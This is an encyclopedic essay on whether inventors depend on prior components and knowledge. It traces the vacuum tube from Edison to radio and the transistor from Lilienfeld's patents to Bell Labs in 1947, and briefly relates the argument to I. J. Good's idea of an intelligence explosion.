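# Do inventors need prior knowledge? The incremental view of invention and what it implies for superintelligence

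## What the incremental view of invention claims

According to the incremental view of invention, people make new technologies out of earlier devices, known natural effects and accumulated knowledge, and imagination alone cannot make up for any that are missing. Sociologists, historians and economists developed this view over roughly the last hundred years, largely in reaction to the idea that great inventions come from great minds. It has since become part of an argument about artificial intelligence. If even the best human inventors had to wait for the necessary parts and knowledge of physics, a machine far cleverer than any of them might have to wait too.

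A brilliant person in 1800 would have lacked the knowledge behind the transistor, a small piece of solid material in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger one. Alessandro Volta had only just built the first battery, nobody knew that electrons existed, and no chemist had isolated silicon. There was also little reason to want a transistor, since there were no telephone lines with fading signals and no electronic computers that needed switches. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, dates the understanding of the main electrical effects to the years between 1800 and 1875, and traces the transistor to the quantum physics of the twentieth century. It is harder to tell from the historical record whether a clever enough person in 1800 could have worked out both ahead of time.

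### Effects, principles and components

A pendulum clock illustrates the terms. An effect is a regularity of nature that a device exploits, such as the nearly constant rate at which a pendulum of a given length swings. Arthur distinguishes the effect from the principle, which is the idea of using the effect for some purpose. In a clock, the principle is to count the swings. Someone had to think of the principle, but the effect already existed. Components are the existing devices, materials and methods used as parts, such as the falling weight, the gears and the dial. Clockmakers already had these from older mechanical clocks. *Technical Change and Capital Formation* (Usher, 1955) reports that the larger religious houses had wanted those older clocks to keep their schedule of services.

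Understanding the principles of a device is not enough to build a working one. Galileo grasped the principles of a pendulum clock, as Usher points out, but nobody produced a complete movement during his lifetime. Christiaan Huygens later made one work.

Who invented a technology, and when, depends on what counts as an invention. Arthur defines an invention as a technology that serves a purpose using a principle new to that purpose. By this definition, James Watt's steam engine, which added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's, was an improvement rather than an invention, despite its economic importance. Usher used a looser definition that included any substantial synthesis of old knowledge with new insight, whether or not the result was practical. The choice of definition affects how gradual the history of technology looks a good deal. Someone who counts only changes of principle will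 see jumps where Usher saw a long series of small steps.

### From the lone genius to accumulated steps

The older view, that an invention is the work of one exceptional mind, has a long history in patent law. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017), a study of early theories of invention, notes that the preamble to the Venetian patent statute of 1474 refers to devices discovered by "men of great genius". In 1941 the United States Supreme Court still required a new device to reveal "the flash of creative genius". But the rival view also appears in patent law. Usher quotes an English judge, Lord Ellenborough, who said in 1803 that machinery is made of common elementary materials and that the invention lies in combining them in a new way for a new and useful end.

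Usher, an economic historian at Harvard, thought talk of genius was misleading because it singles out a few famous acts and leaves out the conditions that made them possible. His own account had four steps. Someone perceives that an existing method is unsatisfactory. Events or experiments then bring together the things a solution needs. An act of insight follows, and then a long period of critical revision. His best example is the locomotive. Richard Trevithick's engine of 1804 ran, but it could not raise enough steam and was too heavy for the cast-iron rails of the day. Timothy Hackworth's *Royal George* of 1826 was clearly better than horses at hauling heavy freight but did not suit passengers. Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* of 1829 brought the essential features together in mature form. By the time its line was complete, engineers had also replaced cast-iron rails with better wrought-iron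 ones, so part of what Trevithick had lacked was better rails.

The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan went further. In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935), he described an invention as an evolution and likened it to a biological process. Important inventions, he thought, grew by what he elsewhere called "petty accretions". He said that nobody ever invented the steamship, which is usually credited to the American Robert Fulton, and that people had been inventing it for centuries and still were. Ballandonne finds him less consistent about genius than this suggests, since Gilfillan also called Fulton a most brilliant inventor and wrote that technical progress owed genius a great debt. The two views are compatible, because inventors can differ enormously in ability and still all depend on what came before them.

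The phrase "new combinations" comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911, in English 1934), he compared ordinary economic life to the circulation of the blood, which changes in arbitrarily small steps as the body grows. He wanted to explain a different kind of change, the kind that alters the channels themselves. Schumpeter saw no conflict between this and Gilfillan's view. In a 1935 letter to Gilfillan, which Ballandonne quotes, he likened innovation to lightning, in which the charge builds up continuously and is released suddenly. Ballandonne reads Gilfillan as studying the social causes of inventions and Schumpeter as studying their economic effects. If that is right, an abrupt upheaval in an industry is not evidence that the technology behind it had no precursors.

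The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that every new artifact descends from an earlier one. Arthur accepts that variation and selection explain how existing technologies improve, but denies that they explain how radically new ones begin. He objects that radar did not emerge from random variation in the radio circuits of the 1930s. The term "incremental" thus covers two different views of invention. For Gilfillan and Basalla, inventions change by small modifications. For Schumpeter and Arthur, invention is mainly recombination, the joining of existing components in a new way, which can be abrupt even when every component is old.

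Arthur's theory is the most developed of these, and his account of the laser printer illustrates it in detail. In the early 1970s Gary Starkweather, at Xerox, wanted computers to print images as well as fixed characters. His idea was to have a computer steer a laser to paint the image onto a copier's drum. Computers, lasers and copiers already existed. But to print a page in a few seconds, the beam had to switch on and off 50 million times a second, so Starkweather developed a very fast shutter. The laser was too heavy to swing back and forth thousands of times a second, so he kept it still and swept the beam with a spinning mirror of many facets. Neighbouring facets then had to line up to within 6 arc-seconds (1/600 of a degree), and machining them that finely cost too much, so he designed a cylindrical lens that corrected for slightly misaligned facets. Arthur calls this process recursive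 because each solution raises smaller problems, and the inventor finishes only when existing elements can solve the problems that remain. This work often takes far more effort than the original idea.

The finished device can then serve as a component in something else, so the stock of components grows. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that are one step away from what already exists, as certain molecules are one reaction away from those on a chemist's shelf. Each step into that set brings further things within reach, so the set expands as people explore it.

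### Where the first components came from

One objection to a theory of recombination is that if every device consists of earlier devices, the series has to start with something that was not a combination. The starting materials also seem far too limited to produce what followed. Arthur (2009) raises this difficulty himself in an interview, *Does Technology Evolve?*, noting that nobody assembles a magnetic resonance scanner from flint and obsidian, the materials toolmakers had 10,000 years ago.

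He replies that people discover phenomena as well as combining components. Occasionally they use existing technologies to capture a newly found phenomenon, which then becomes a building block like any other. For the scanner, that phenomenon was nuclear magnetic resonance, the way certain atomic nuclei respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, a magazine article from the same year, Arthur extends the argument to the earliest humans, who picked up phenomena lying around on "nature's floor". They used strong, flexible fibres as bindings and the heat from friction to make fire, which let them smelt metal. They then combined a metal head with a braided fibre to make an axe.

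This stops the regress, but it also changes the theory. Invention now depends on both discovery and combination, which need not proceed at the same rate but are not independent. Radio waves bounce off metal, but people needed high-frequency transmitters and receivers to turn that fact into radar. An inventor with poor instruments therefore lacks access to effects as well as parts. The sociologist William Ogburn argued more generally in 1922 that the more people have to invent with, the more they invent, and that nobody could have invented the street car from the material culture of the last ice age. Arthur (2016) reproduces the passage in *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*, a set of lecture slides.

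### Building, imagining and limits

Ogburn's remark seems hard to dispute, but it is easy to slide from it to much bolder conclusions, so it helps to distinguish three claims. The distinction and its labels are this reference's own.

The incremental view holds that every working invention consists of parts, materials and effects already available to its makers. It also holds that inventors cannot even conceive of a device until someone knows the relevant parts or effects. On this view, a far more intelligent designer would have to go through much the same steps at much the same pace.

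The atomic bomb fits the claim about building, since every part had to exist before the bomb could, but the idea behind it came years earlier. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after physicists discovered the neutron. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that would make such a reaction possible in uranium, so Szilard did not know of any material in which his idea would work. To build the bomb, Arthur writes, engineers had to separate two nearly identical forms of uranium. One of their methods, diffusion through a porous barrier, could enrich the material by a factor of only 1.0043 per unit even in ideal conditions, so they needed thousands of units in a row. The uranium gas also attacked the organic seals in the pumps and pipes, and engineers solved this with a new plastic, Teflon.

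A weaker version of the claim about imagining survives this case, since Szilard did need the neutron. Arthur defends something like it when he writes that inventors never get their principles from nothing. In 1929, Frank Whittle was looking for a way to drive aircraft at high altitude. He considered rockets, rotating nozzles, turbine-driven propellers and a fan powered by a piston engine, all ideas already in use for other purposes, before he thought of replacing the piston engine with a turbine. His example is good evidence about where ideas come from, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on how far an idea can get ahead of the parts it requires.

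Inventions that came late are the most informative cases for the claim about limits. Kary Mullis, who devised the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying a stretch of DNA many times, said of his scheme that "every step involved had been done already". If so, someone only had to combine the steps, and a designer who searched the same stock of parts faster might have found the method sooner, which is consistent with the claim about building. Penicillin is a more mixed example. John Tyndall noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1876, Alexander Fleming described a use for it after 1928, and a usable drug took another 13 years. Some of that delay was due to inattention, but the chemists who finally purified the substance also had methods that Tyndall's contemporaries may not have had. Lack of money also causes delay. Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, complained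 that basic inventions such as television and the helicopter took so long to mature that a 17-year patent expired before it could reward the early inventors, and he blamed the lack of effective support for developing them. Only delays caused by missing parts or undiscovered effects support the claim about limits, and an invention's date alone does not show what delayed it.

The claim about building, as its defenders usually put it, also has a loophole. Arthur allows an invention to use components that already exist or that people can create from existing ones, but he doesn't limit how many intermediate components a single designer may create on the way to a goal, or how quickly. Starkweather worked through several problems of this kind in one project, and the claim can also be true of a designer who works through several hundred.

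The claim about limits opposes an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it could design a machine better than itself, that machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers now more often use the term superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good infers better machines directly from skill at design. Someone who accepts the claim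 about limits will object that a better machine also needs components and effects, and that even an ultraintelligent designer has to search for the ones nobody has found yet.

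## The vacuum tube: from a light-bulb fault to radio

The vacuum tube is a good test of these claims because patents, scientific papers and several lawsuits document most of the steps from Thomas Edison's light bulbs to radio broadcasting. It also looks like a clear example of the incremental view. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) opens with this example. In its account, engineers built the amplifier around the triode, a tube with three electrodes (conducting parts). The amplifier led to the oscillator, which generates steady waves, and radio transmitters and receivers used both. The physicist Robert Millikan, who had trained one of the engineers involved, takes a similar view in his half of Millikan and Ballard's *Report of Historical Committee* (1931), where he denies that anyone invented radio.

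### Edison's lamps and Fleming's valve

The carbon filaments of early light bulbs slowly blackened the inside of the glass. While looking into this fault, Edison noticed that a clear line often remained, as if one leg of the looped filament had cast a shadow. The shadow always came from the leg connected to the positive side of the supply, so particles seemed to be flying off the negative leg. In a statement for Sharp's *The Edison Effect and its Modern Applications* (1922), Edison recalled that he first pasted tin foil on the outside of a bulb and connected it to a galvanometer, which detects small currents. The needle went off the scale. He then put wires and plates inside the bulb and found that a current crossed the empty space when he joined the plate to the positive end of the filament, but not when he joined it to the negative end.

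The current flows because a hot filament gives off electrons, which carry a negative charge, and a positive plate attracts them. Physicists identified the electron only in 1897, and Edison thought that charged gas and fragments of filament carried the current. He still learned enough to use the effect in a voltage indicator for his lighting networks. He asked for broad patent claims on the indicator in a *Technical Note* of 13 October 1883 and filed the application a month later. In January 1884 he wrote in the margin of a letter from William Symes Andrews that the glowing of the carbon was the only reason for the current. The indicator consisted of an ordinary lamp, a galvanometer and one new part, the plate. According to Sharp, it failed in practice because its readings drifted, probably due to an unstable vacuum.

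The British engineer John Ambrose Fleming advised Edison's company in London and studied the effect. His paper *On electric discharge between electrodes at different temperatures in air* dates Edison's observation to 1884, although the note shows that Edison had a working indicator by October 1883. Two decades later Fleming was a consultant to the Marconi company and needed a better detector of radio signals. A radio wave pushes current back and forth too fast for a telephone earpiece to follow, and the pushes cancel out. A lamp with a plate lets current through in only one direction, so it turns the wave into a one-way current that an instrument can register. History of Information's *John Ambrose Fleming Invents the Vacuum Tube, Beginning Electronics* dates his patent application to 16 November 1904 and the British patent to 21 September 1905.

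Fleming contributed a new purpose for the tube. EBSCO's *Fleming Patents the First Vacuum Tube* points out that the German physicist Arthur Wehnelt had already applied for a patent on a similar tube, but he mentioned only low-frequency jobs such as charging batteries. Fleming's valve still counts as an invention under W. Brian Arthur's definition, which requires a principle new to its purpose. Missing parts explain little of the 21 years between Edison's patent application and Fleming's. Nobody had deliberately produced radio waves when Edison applied in 1883, but Heinrich Hertz did so within five years, so their absence explains only the first part of the delay.

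### De Forest's grid

The American inventor Lee de Forest reached the tube partly through a mistake. In *The Audion*, de Forest (1907) describes how his gas lamp dimmed one night in 1900 whenever he ran a spark coil across the room. He thought the flame was responding to radio waves. When he shut the coil in a closet, the effect disappeared, because the flame had been responding to the noise of the spark. But he was already convinced that hot gas should respond to radio waves too. He added potassium salts to a flame until he heard a faint response in a telephone, then tried an electric arc, and finally turned to the thin gas around a lamp filament.

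It is hard to say how much de Forest took from Fleming. In a lecture in October 1906, de Forest traced his work to flames and to earlier German experiments on hot wires in glass vessels, but he also discussed Fleming's valve. The courts later held that his tube infringed Fleming's patent. Before he added the grid, de Forest did make one important change by connecting a separate battery between filament and plate, so that the radio signal controlled the battery's current and no longer had to supply all the energy.

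De Forest added the third electrode within months. *Device for amplifying feeble electrical currents* (1907), a patent he filed on 25 October 1906, proposed several ways for a weak current to alter a stronger one, including magnets that moved the plate. *Space telegraphy*, a patent filed on 29 January 1907 and issued on 18 February 1908, described a much simpler design, with a bent wire, the grid, between the filament and the plate. De Forest reported that experiments had shown the grid made the detector more sensitive. He declined to explain why, since any explanation would be complicated and "merely tentative".

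### How a triode amplifies

Electrons have to pass through the grid to reach the plate. If the grid is slightly negative, it repels some of them, and the current falls. If it becomes less negative, more get through. Because the grid sits close to the filament, a small change in its voltage has a large effect on the current.

Suppose, in round figures, that a 100-volt battery drives a current of 1 milliampere through a tube and a 50,000-ohm resistor in series. The voltage across each is then 50 volts. If making the grid 0.1 volts less negative raises the current by 0.02 milliamperes, the voltage across the resistor rises by 1 volt, ten times the change on the grid. If a second, identical tube takes that 1-volt change as its input, the two together amplify the signal a hundredfold. The extra energy comes from the battery. The signal itself supplies very little, because a negative grid collects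 almost no electrons.

De Forest put the word "amplifying" in a patent title in 1906 and had the grid by early 1907, but working amplifiers took several more years. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, finds no successful use of the triode as an amplifier before 1911. The earliest record it gives is a German patent application by Otto von Bronk, dated 2 September 1911. Espenschied (1959), in *Discussion of "A History of Some Foundations of Modern Radio-Electronic Technology"*, credits Fritz Lowenstein with turning the detector into an amplifier, and Arthur and Polak date the amplifier circuit to 1912. Whichever date is right, De Forest had both the goal and the main component about five years earlier.

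### The gas in the tube

One reason for the delay was that the tubes were erratic, and de Forest misunderstood why. He thought they depended on the thin gas left in the bulb, which his patents describe as a sensitive conducting medium. According to the website United States Early Radio History, his company warned against too high a vacuum. It also had to test and grade its bulbs one at a time, because a hundred bulbs might include one or twenty of "X grade". The US Navy later ordered 2,000 tubes and rejected 90 percent of them.

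His belief had some basis. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in the patent case *DeForest Radio Co. v. General Electric Co.* (1931) explains that above roughly 20 to 30 volts, electrons hit gas atoms hard enough to knock more electrons loose. This increases the current and can make a gassy tube more sensitive than a highly evacuated one. But the amount of gas differs from tube to tube, and the hot filament releases more of it during use, so the current is unpredictable. At higher voltages the tube fills with a blue glow and stops working. The two sides disagreed about whether de Forest had deliberately made better vacuums in 1911 and 1912, so he may have been less committed to using gas than his patents suggest.

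Edwin Howard Armstrong, an engineer at Columbia University, measured how the grid affected the current. *Operating Features of the Audion* (Armstrong, 1914) reports tests on a tube with so little gas that electrons alone carried the current. He varied the grid from 10 volts negative to 10 volts positive and plotted the plate current at each step. Starting from zero, a negative charge on the grid reduced the current and a positive charge increased it. He also built a tube with a plate on each side of the filament but a grid on only one side. Less current reached the plate behind the grid, because electrons had collected on the grid and were repelling the others.

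De Forest replied that he had often seen a positive charge on the grid reduce the current. In the discussion printed with Armstrong's *Some Recent Developments in the Audion Receiver* (1915), Armstrong attributed this to gas in the tube. Positively charged gas atoms can settle on the grid and raise it to, say, 3 volts positive. An experimenter who then connects a 1-volt battery to make the grid "positive" lowers it from 3 volts to 1, so the current falls. De Forest complained, with some justice, that Armstrong was describing a different kind of tube from the one people were buying. Armstrong's curve shows that a triode can amplify without gas, which de Forest's explanation could not account for, but it doesn't rule out that gas had an effect in the tubes on sale.

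By then two companies were already making such tubes. American Telephone and Telegraph needed a repeater, a device that boosts a fading voice signal, for a telephone line from New York to San Francisco. It had hired Harold Arnold from Millikan's laboratory because he knew how electrons behave in a vacuum. Arnold first saw de Forest's tube on 1 November 1912. According to Millikan and Ballard, he immediately explained that gas was causing the trouble and that removing it would fix the tube. A colleague, Edwin Colpitts, doubted that electrons would leave the filament without gas. Langmuir (1915), in *The Pure Electron Discharge. And its Applications in Radio Telegraphy and Telephony*, found that most earlier opinion also held electron currents to be impossible in a pure vacuum.

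Irving Langmuir, at General Electric, answered that doubt by trapping the remaining gas in charcoal cooled with liquid air and showing that the current continued. In a good vacuum, electrons already in the space limit the current by repelling those still leaving the filament. The current grows as the voltage to the power 3/2, so four times the voltage gives eight times the current, until the filament can supply no more electrons. Arnold worked out the same law in December 1912, though Child had published it in 1911, as Radio News' *Vacuum Tube Saga* (1944) notes.

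General Electric patented the high-vacuum tube in Langmuir's name, but the Supreme Court struck the patent down in 1931. The Court reasoned that the harmful effects of gas and the ways to remove it were already known, so a skilled engineer could be expected to use that knowledge. In an amendment to the opinion, it also rejected Langmuir's claimed date of August 1912 and agreed that Arnold had come first, in November 1912. The story of Arnold's instant diagnosis deserves some caution because William Ballard, who tells it, worked for the telephone company and was on the legal brief against Langmuir's patent.

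The triode fits the claim about building, since de Forest made it from a lamp, a plate, a wire and a battery. But an inventor can use an effect while having the wrong theory of it, as de Forest did. Arnold already understood most of the theory when he got the device that November. That understanding also depended on earlier equipment, because nobody could settle the argument about gas without a way to remove nearly all of it from the tube.

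Arnold's speed is some evidence against the claim about limits, since he saw in a day what de Forest had missed for nearly six years. It isn't strong evidence about intelligence alone, because Arnold had learned from years of laboratory work that de Forest had not done. Arnold also needed almost another year to improve the filaments, the tube structure and the vacuum before a trial on working telephone lines began in October 1913.

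### Feedback and the heterodyne idea

Armstrong's best-known contribution, the feedback circuit of 1912–13, came before he published these measurements. He wanted to make weak radio signals louder, and he noticed that the plate current carried an enlarged copy of the incoming radio wave, which ordinary receivers did not use. He placed a coil in the plate circuit beside a coil in the grid circuit, so that part of the enlarged wave returned to the grid and the tube amplified it again. Coils and tuned circuits were standard radio parts, and only the way he connected them was new.

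If an amplifier multiplies its input by A, and a fraction f of its output returns in step with the signal, the output is A × (signal + f × output), so the total amplification is A / (1 − fA). With an amplifier of 10, returning 5 percent of the output gives a total of 20, and returning 9 percent gives 100. At 10 percent the formula breaks down, because the returned part is as large as the input that produced it. The circuit then becomes an oscillator, which keeps running with no signal. In practice any small disturbance starts it, the coil and capacitor in the tuned circuit largely set its frequency, and the limits of the tube stop the wave from growing forever. Armstrong could hear the oscillation start as a faint click in the headphones.

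De Forest also claimed this discovery. Vacuum Tube Archive's *DeForest Notes* (2023) reproduces a court print of his notebooks. The print includes experiments on "gas action" oscillations from June 1912 and a short entry of 17 April 1913 that he said recorded a working version. The courts eventually ruled for de Forest, though many engineers continued to credit Armstrong.

The oscillator solved a problem in receiving continuous waves. Older spark transmitters sent waves in bursts, and the listener heard the rate of the bursts as a rough note. A continuous wave has no bursts, so an ordinary detector turns it into a steady, silent current. If the receiver adds a second wave of slightly different frequency, the two drift in and out of step, and their combined strength rises and falls at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. In Armstrong's example, a signal of 50,000 cycles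 per second and a local wave of 49,000 produce a clear tone of 1,000. A single tube could generate the local wave, amplify the signal and detect the result. Armstrong reported that Columbia University received high-power stations from Germany to Honolulu day and night with one such tube.

Earlier continuous-wave transmitters used electric arcs or high-speed alternators, and an arc station in Canada was Armstrong's worst source of interference. Tubes made continuous waves much easier to receive and then to produce. Millikan describes telephone engineers sending speech 200 miles from Long Island to Delaware at Easter 1915 and, later that year, using more and stronger tubes to send it from Virginia to Paris and Honolulu. Langmuir's tubes could produce up to a kilowatt as oscillators, according to IEEE Cincinnati (2009).

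Arthur and Polak place the heterodyne mixer, which combines two frequencies, after the oscillator. That order is right for practical equipment, but Reginald Fessenden, a Canadian radio engineer, proposed heterodyne reception in the first years of the twentieth century, about a decade before Armstrong's circuit. Arcs and alternators could in principle supply the second wave, but they were poorly suited to the job. Even in 1915, Armstrong found that the frequency of alternators at sending stations wavered too much for his sharpest tuning.

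Fessenden's idea therefore counts against the strong form of the claim about imagining, since he thought of the receiver before anyone had a practical source for one of its two waves. His idea is consistent with the weaker form, because the effect it relied on was familiar. Piano tuners had long listened for the beats between two strings slightly out of tune, and Fessenden applied the same effect to electrical waves. He could also specify what the missing component had to do without knowing that a tube oscillator could do it. The component had to produce a steady wave at a frequency the operator could choose.

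## The transistor: patented in the 1920s, working in 1947

The triode gave engineers fine control over a current, but it needed a glass bulb, a good vacuum and a hot filament that used a lot of power and eventually burned out. Julius Lilienfeld, a physicist who had taught at Leipzig, proposed getting the same control inside a solid. He applied for a patent in Canada on 22 October 1925 and in the United States on 8 October 1926. In the preface to the American patent, quoted in Bottom's *Invention of the Solid-State Amplifier*, Lilienfeld notes that engineers had generally used "thermionic tubes or valves" for this job. IEEE-USA InSight says he wanted a solid replacement for the triode, with radio in mind.

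Lilienfeld's first design copied the layout of the triode tube. Two metal coatings lay on a glass plate with a narrow gap between them, and the edge of a piece of aluminium foil, about a ten-thousandth of an inch thick, ran in the gap. A thin film of copper and sulphur covered everything. Current was to flow through the film from one coating to the other, as it flows from filament to plate in a triode, and a voltage on the foil would control it, as the grid does. *Device for controlling electric current*, a patent he filed in March 1928, replaced the foil with an aluminium base covered in a very thin layer of its own oxide, an insulator. A film of copper sulphide lay on top of the oxide and was to approach "molecular thickness" along one line.

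Oskar Heil, a German engineer, had much the same idea in 1934, when he was at Cambridge University, according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*. In *Postupak za upravljanje i pojačanje električnih struja*, the Yugoslav version of his patent, Heil (1936) also begins with tubes and remarks that his layers could form amplifiers in a similar way. He suggests making the layers from tellurium, iodine, copper oxide or vanadium pentoxide. The best thickness depends on how well each material conducts, and he tells builders to find it by preliminary trials.

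### The field effect

Both men relied on what physicists now call the field effect. A metal plate and a film separated by a thin insulator form a capacitor. Charging the plate positively draws extra electrons into the film, and charging it negatively drives electrons out. Since electrons carry the current along the film, the voltage on the plate controls how well the film conducts. Almost no current crosses the insulator, so the plate uses very little power, like the grid of a triode.

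The effect is useful only if the film contains few mobile charges. A plate might draw 100 billion extra electrons into each square centimetre of a film a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. A metal film of that thickness already holds nearly a billion billion free electrons per square centimetre, so the change would be too small to notice. A semiconductor, a material that conducts worse than a metal but better than an insulator, might hold only 100 billion, and the plate would then roughly double the current. The film also has to be thin, because the extra charge collects near the surface and a thick film would carry most of its current deeper down. The Polish version of Heil's patent, *Przyrząd do rozrządu i wzmacniania prądów elektrycznych* (1938), therefore calls for layers that the field can penetrate.

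Probably neither man had a working amplifier. Bottom, who had directed semiconductor research at Motorola, concluded from the patents in 1964 that Lilienfeld had built and used amplifiers identical in principle to the modern transistor. He thought Lilienfeld's explanation, that the field lined up electric dipoles in the film, was probably wrong. Hull, Haviland and colleagues (1964), in *Correspondence*, replied that Bottom had mistaken field-effect devices for a different kind of transistor. The Computer History Museum knows of no record that Lilienfeld or Heil built a functioning device. Heil claimed that someone had observed the effect, but the Yugoslav patent contains no measurements.

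In 1938, Robert Pohl and Rudolf Hilsch at Göttingen built a different kind of solid amplifier that did work. They put three electrodes on potassium bromide crystals and reported amplifying signals of about one cycle per second. That is hundreds of times too slow for speech, and nothing practical came of the device.

### Quantum theory, Ohl's silicon and radar

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, also started from the triode. They already had a solid counterpart of the diode, the two-electrode tube, in the contact between a metal and a semiconductor, which current crosses much more easily in one direction than in the other. Early radio listeners had used such contacts as detectors, pressing a fine wire against a crystal. *The Transistor* (Hoddeson, 2002), a chapter in a biography of the physicist John Bardeen, reports that many researchers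 in the 1930s asked what could serve as the grid in a crystal, since adding a grid turns a diode into a triode.

William Shockley tried an actual grid. He took a piece of copper porch screen that had weathered for years, touched two wires to the green oxide on either side, and hoped the screen would control the current between them. In December 1939 he wrote that an amplifier using semiconductors instead of a vacuum was "in principle possible". He asked the experimenter Walter Brattain to build a better version. Brattain laughed, because the layer that blocks the current is only ten-thousandths of a centimetre thick and nobody had a way to put a screen inside it. He built the device anyway and saw no effect. The triode was a poor guide here, because nobody could fit a grid into the crystal.

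By then physicists had a much better theory of semiconductors. According to quantum mechanics, electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands, and a completely full band carries no current. In a semiconductor, a few electrons escape from a full band into an empty one. These electrons can move, and so can the vacancies they leave behind, called holes. A hole behaves like a positive charge, because each time a neighbouring electron fills it, the vacancy shifts the other way. Rudolf Peierls alluded to holes in 1929, and Werner Heisenberg and Alan Wilson described them properly in 1931. In this theory, even traces of impurity have a large effect, because some impurities supply extra electrons, making the material n-type, and others supply extra holes, making it p-type.

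This explains why early experiments gave erratic results. Russell Ohl, a radio engineer at Bell, tested more than 100 materials as detectors of high-frequency waves and found silicon the best. But each sample worked only at certain "hot spots", and the direction in which current flowed easily could change from place to place. In 1940 he noticed that one piece of silicon produced a surprisingly large voltage when he shone a flashlight on it. He found that it contained a boundary between p-type and n-type silicon, a p–n junction that nobody had designed. Hoddeson thinks further study of the junction might have led to an amplifier, but Ohl moved to other problems because of the war.

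The war also created demand for better crystals. Radar receivers had to convert very high-frequency signals to lower frequencies before amplifying them, and a metal point on silicon or germanium could do this at frequencies where a tube diode could not. Laboratories therefore spent the war purifying both elements, adding chosen impurities and refining the metal points. A group at Purdue University under Karl Lark-Horovitz developed "high-back-voltage" germanium, which strongly resisted current in the wrong direction. None of this work was meant to produce an amplifier. *Echoes of the Past* (Kaufman, Kesler and colleagues, 2023) considers it fairly safe to say that nobody would have discovered the transistor in 1947 without this germanium.

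### The charges at the surface

Shockley returned to the problem in April 1945 with a proper field-effect design, which applied an electric field across a thin slab of silicon. It failed too. Using the best theory available, he calculated that any change in conductivity must have been less than 1/1,500 of what he had predicted, because he would have detected a larger one. In the example above, the current would have risen by less than a tenth of a percent instead of doubling.

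In October 1945 he asked Bardeen, who had just joined the laboratory, to check the calculation. Bardeen found no mistake and concluded that the theory was incomplete. By March 1946 Bardeen had an explanation. A crystal's regular pattern of atoms stops at its surface, and electrons can get trapped there in what physicists call surface states. When the plate draws extra electrons into the slab, most of them get trapped this way and cannot carry current. The trapped electrons also shield the interior from the field.

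Bardeen suggested testing this by cooling the semiconductor until the trapped electrons froze in place and could no longer respond to the field. Gerald Pearson did so with liquid nitrogen, applied 500 volts and saw a field effect, although it was 50 times smaller than the theory predicted. Bardeen inferred that electrons also moved less freely in thin films than in solid pieces. Shockley's design therefore had two faults, neither of which Lilienfeld or Heil had mentioned. The group made little progress for another 18 months.

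### The point-contact transistor

The next advance began in November 1947, when condensation was spoiling one of Brattain's measurements. Pumping the water out properly would have taken two weeks, so he tried dunking the apparatus in various liquids instead. He found that the effect of light on the silicon grew when the liquid conducted electricity through ions. Robert Gibney, a chemist, suggested varying the voltage on the liquid. Ions in the liquid could produce a field strong enough to overcome the surface states. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997), which draws on the laboratory notebooks, dates this result to 17 November.

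Four days later Bardeen proposed an amplifier that used this result. In his design, a wax-insulated tungsten point pressed through a drop of water onto silicon with a thin surface layer of the opposite conductivity type. The device increased current and power but not voltage, and it worked only up to about ten cycles per second. Bardeen favoured it partly because wartime work had made metal points routine, so one could "set up and do in a day" the experiment.

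Much of what followed surprised both men:

- On 8 December Bardeen suggested replacing the silicon with Purdue's germanium, and Brattain happened to have a piece in the laboratory. The power gain rose to 330, but the voltage on the drop had to have the opposite sign from the one they expected. Bardeen guessed that holes were carrying the current near the surface.
- Two days later another sample gave a power gain of 6,000. It still could not follow speech, because the ions in the liquid moved too slowly. Brattain noticed that the liquid had left a green oxide on the germanium, and they decided to use this film as the insulator.
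- Gibney evaporated a gold spot onto the film, with a hole in the middle for the metal point. An electrical discharge ruined the hole, so Brattain placed the point beside the gold. What he didn't know was that germanium oxide dissolves in water. He had washed it off along with the old liquid, and the gold was touching the bare germanium.
- On 15 December this faulty device doubled the voltage at frequencies from 10 to 10,000 cycles per second, but only when the gold was positive. A field-effect device should have behaved the other way round.

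The gold was putting holes into the germanium. Bardeen reasoned that the holes would have a much larger effect if the two contacts were only about a thousandth of an inch apart. Brattain wrapped gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil along the edge with a razor and pressed the wedge onto the germanium with a spring. The gap was about 0.004 centimetres. On 16 December the device worked on the first trial, with a voltage gain of 15 and a power gain of 1.3 at 1,000 cycles per second. When it stopped working, Brattain wiggled it. A week later the group played speech through it for Bell executives.

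In this point-contact transistor, one strip of foil, the emitter, has a small positive voltage and sends holes into the thin p-type layer at the surface of n-type germanium. The other strip, the collector, has a larger negative voltage, applied in the direction that normally lets little current through. Holes from the emitter drift to the collector and increase its current. A weak signal can control a stronger one because pushing holes in at the emitter takes little power, while a stronger battery drives the collector circuit. The device depends on adding charges of the less common kind to a crystal, called minority-carrier injection, which Lilienfeld's and Heil's designs did not need.

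Bardeen and Brattain still described the transistor as a kind of vacuum tube. On 19 December Brattain wrote of the "grid" (the emitter) supplying holes to the "plate" (the collector). In his notebook on 24 December, Bardeen instead compared the emitter to the filament and the germanium's grounded base to the grid, an analogy he credited to Shockley. They had the device working before they had settled which part of a triode each contact resembled. They were also unsure how far below the surface the holes travelled. John Shive settled this by February 1948 with an experiment showing that holes could cross the body of the crystal.

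### Near misses at Purdue and a second device in Paris

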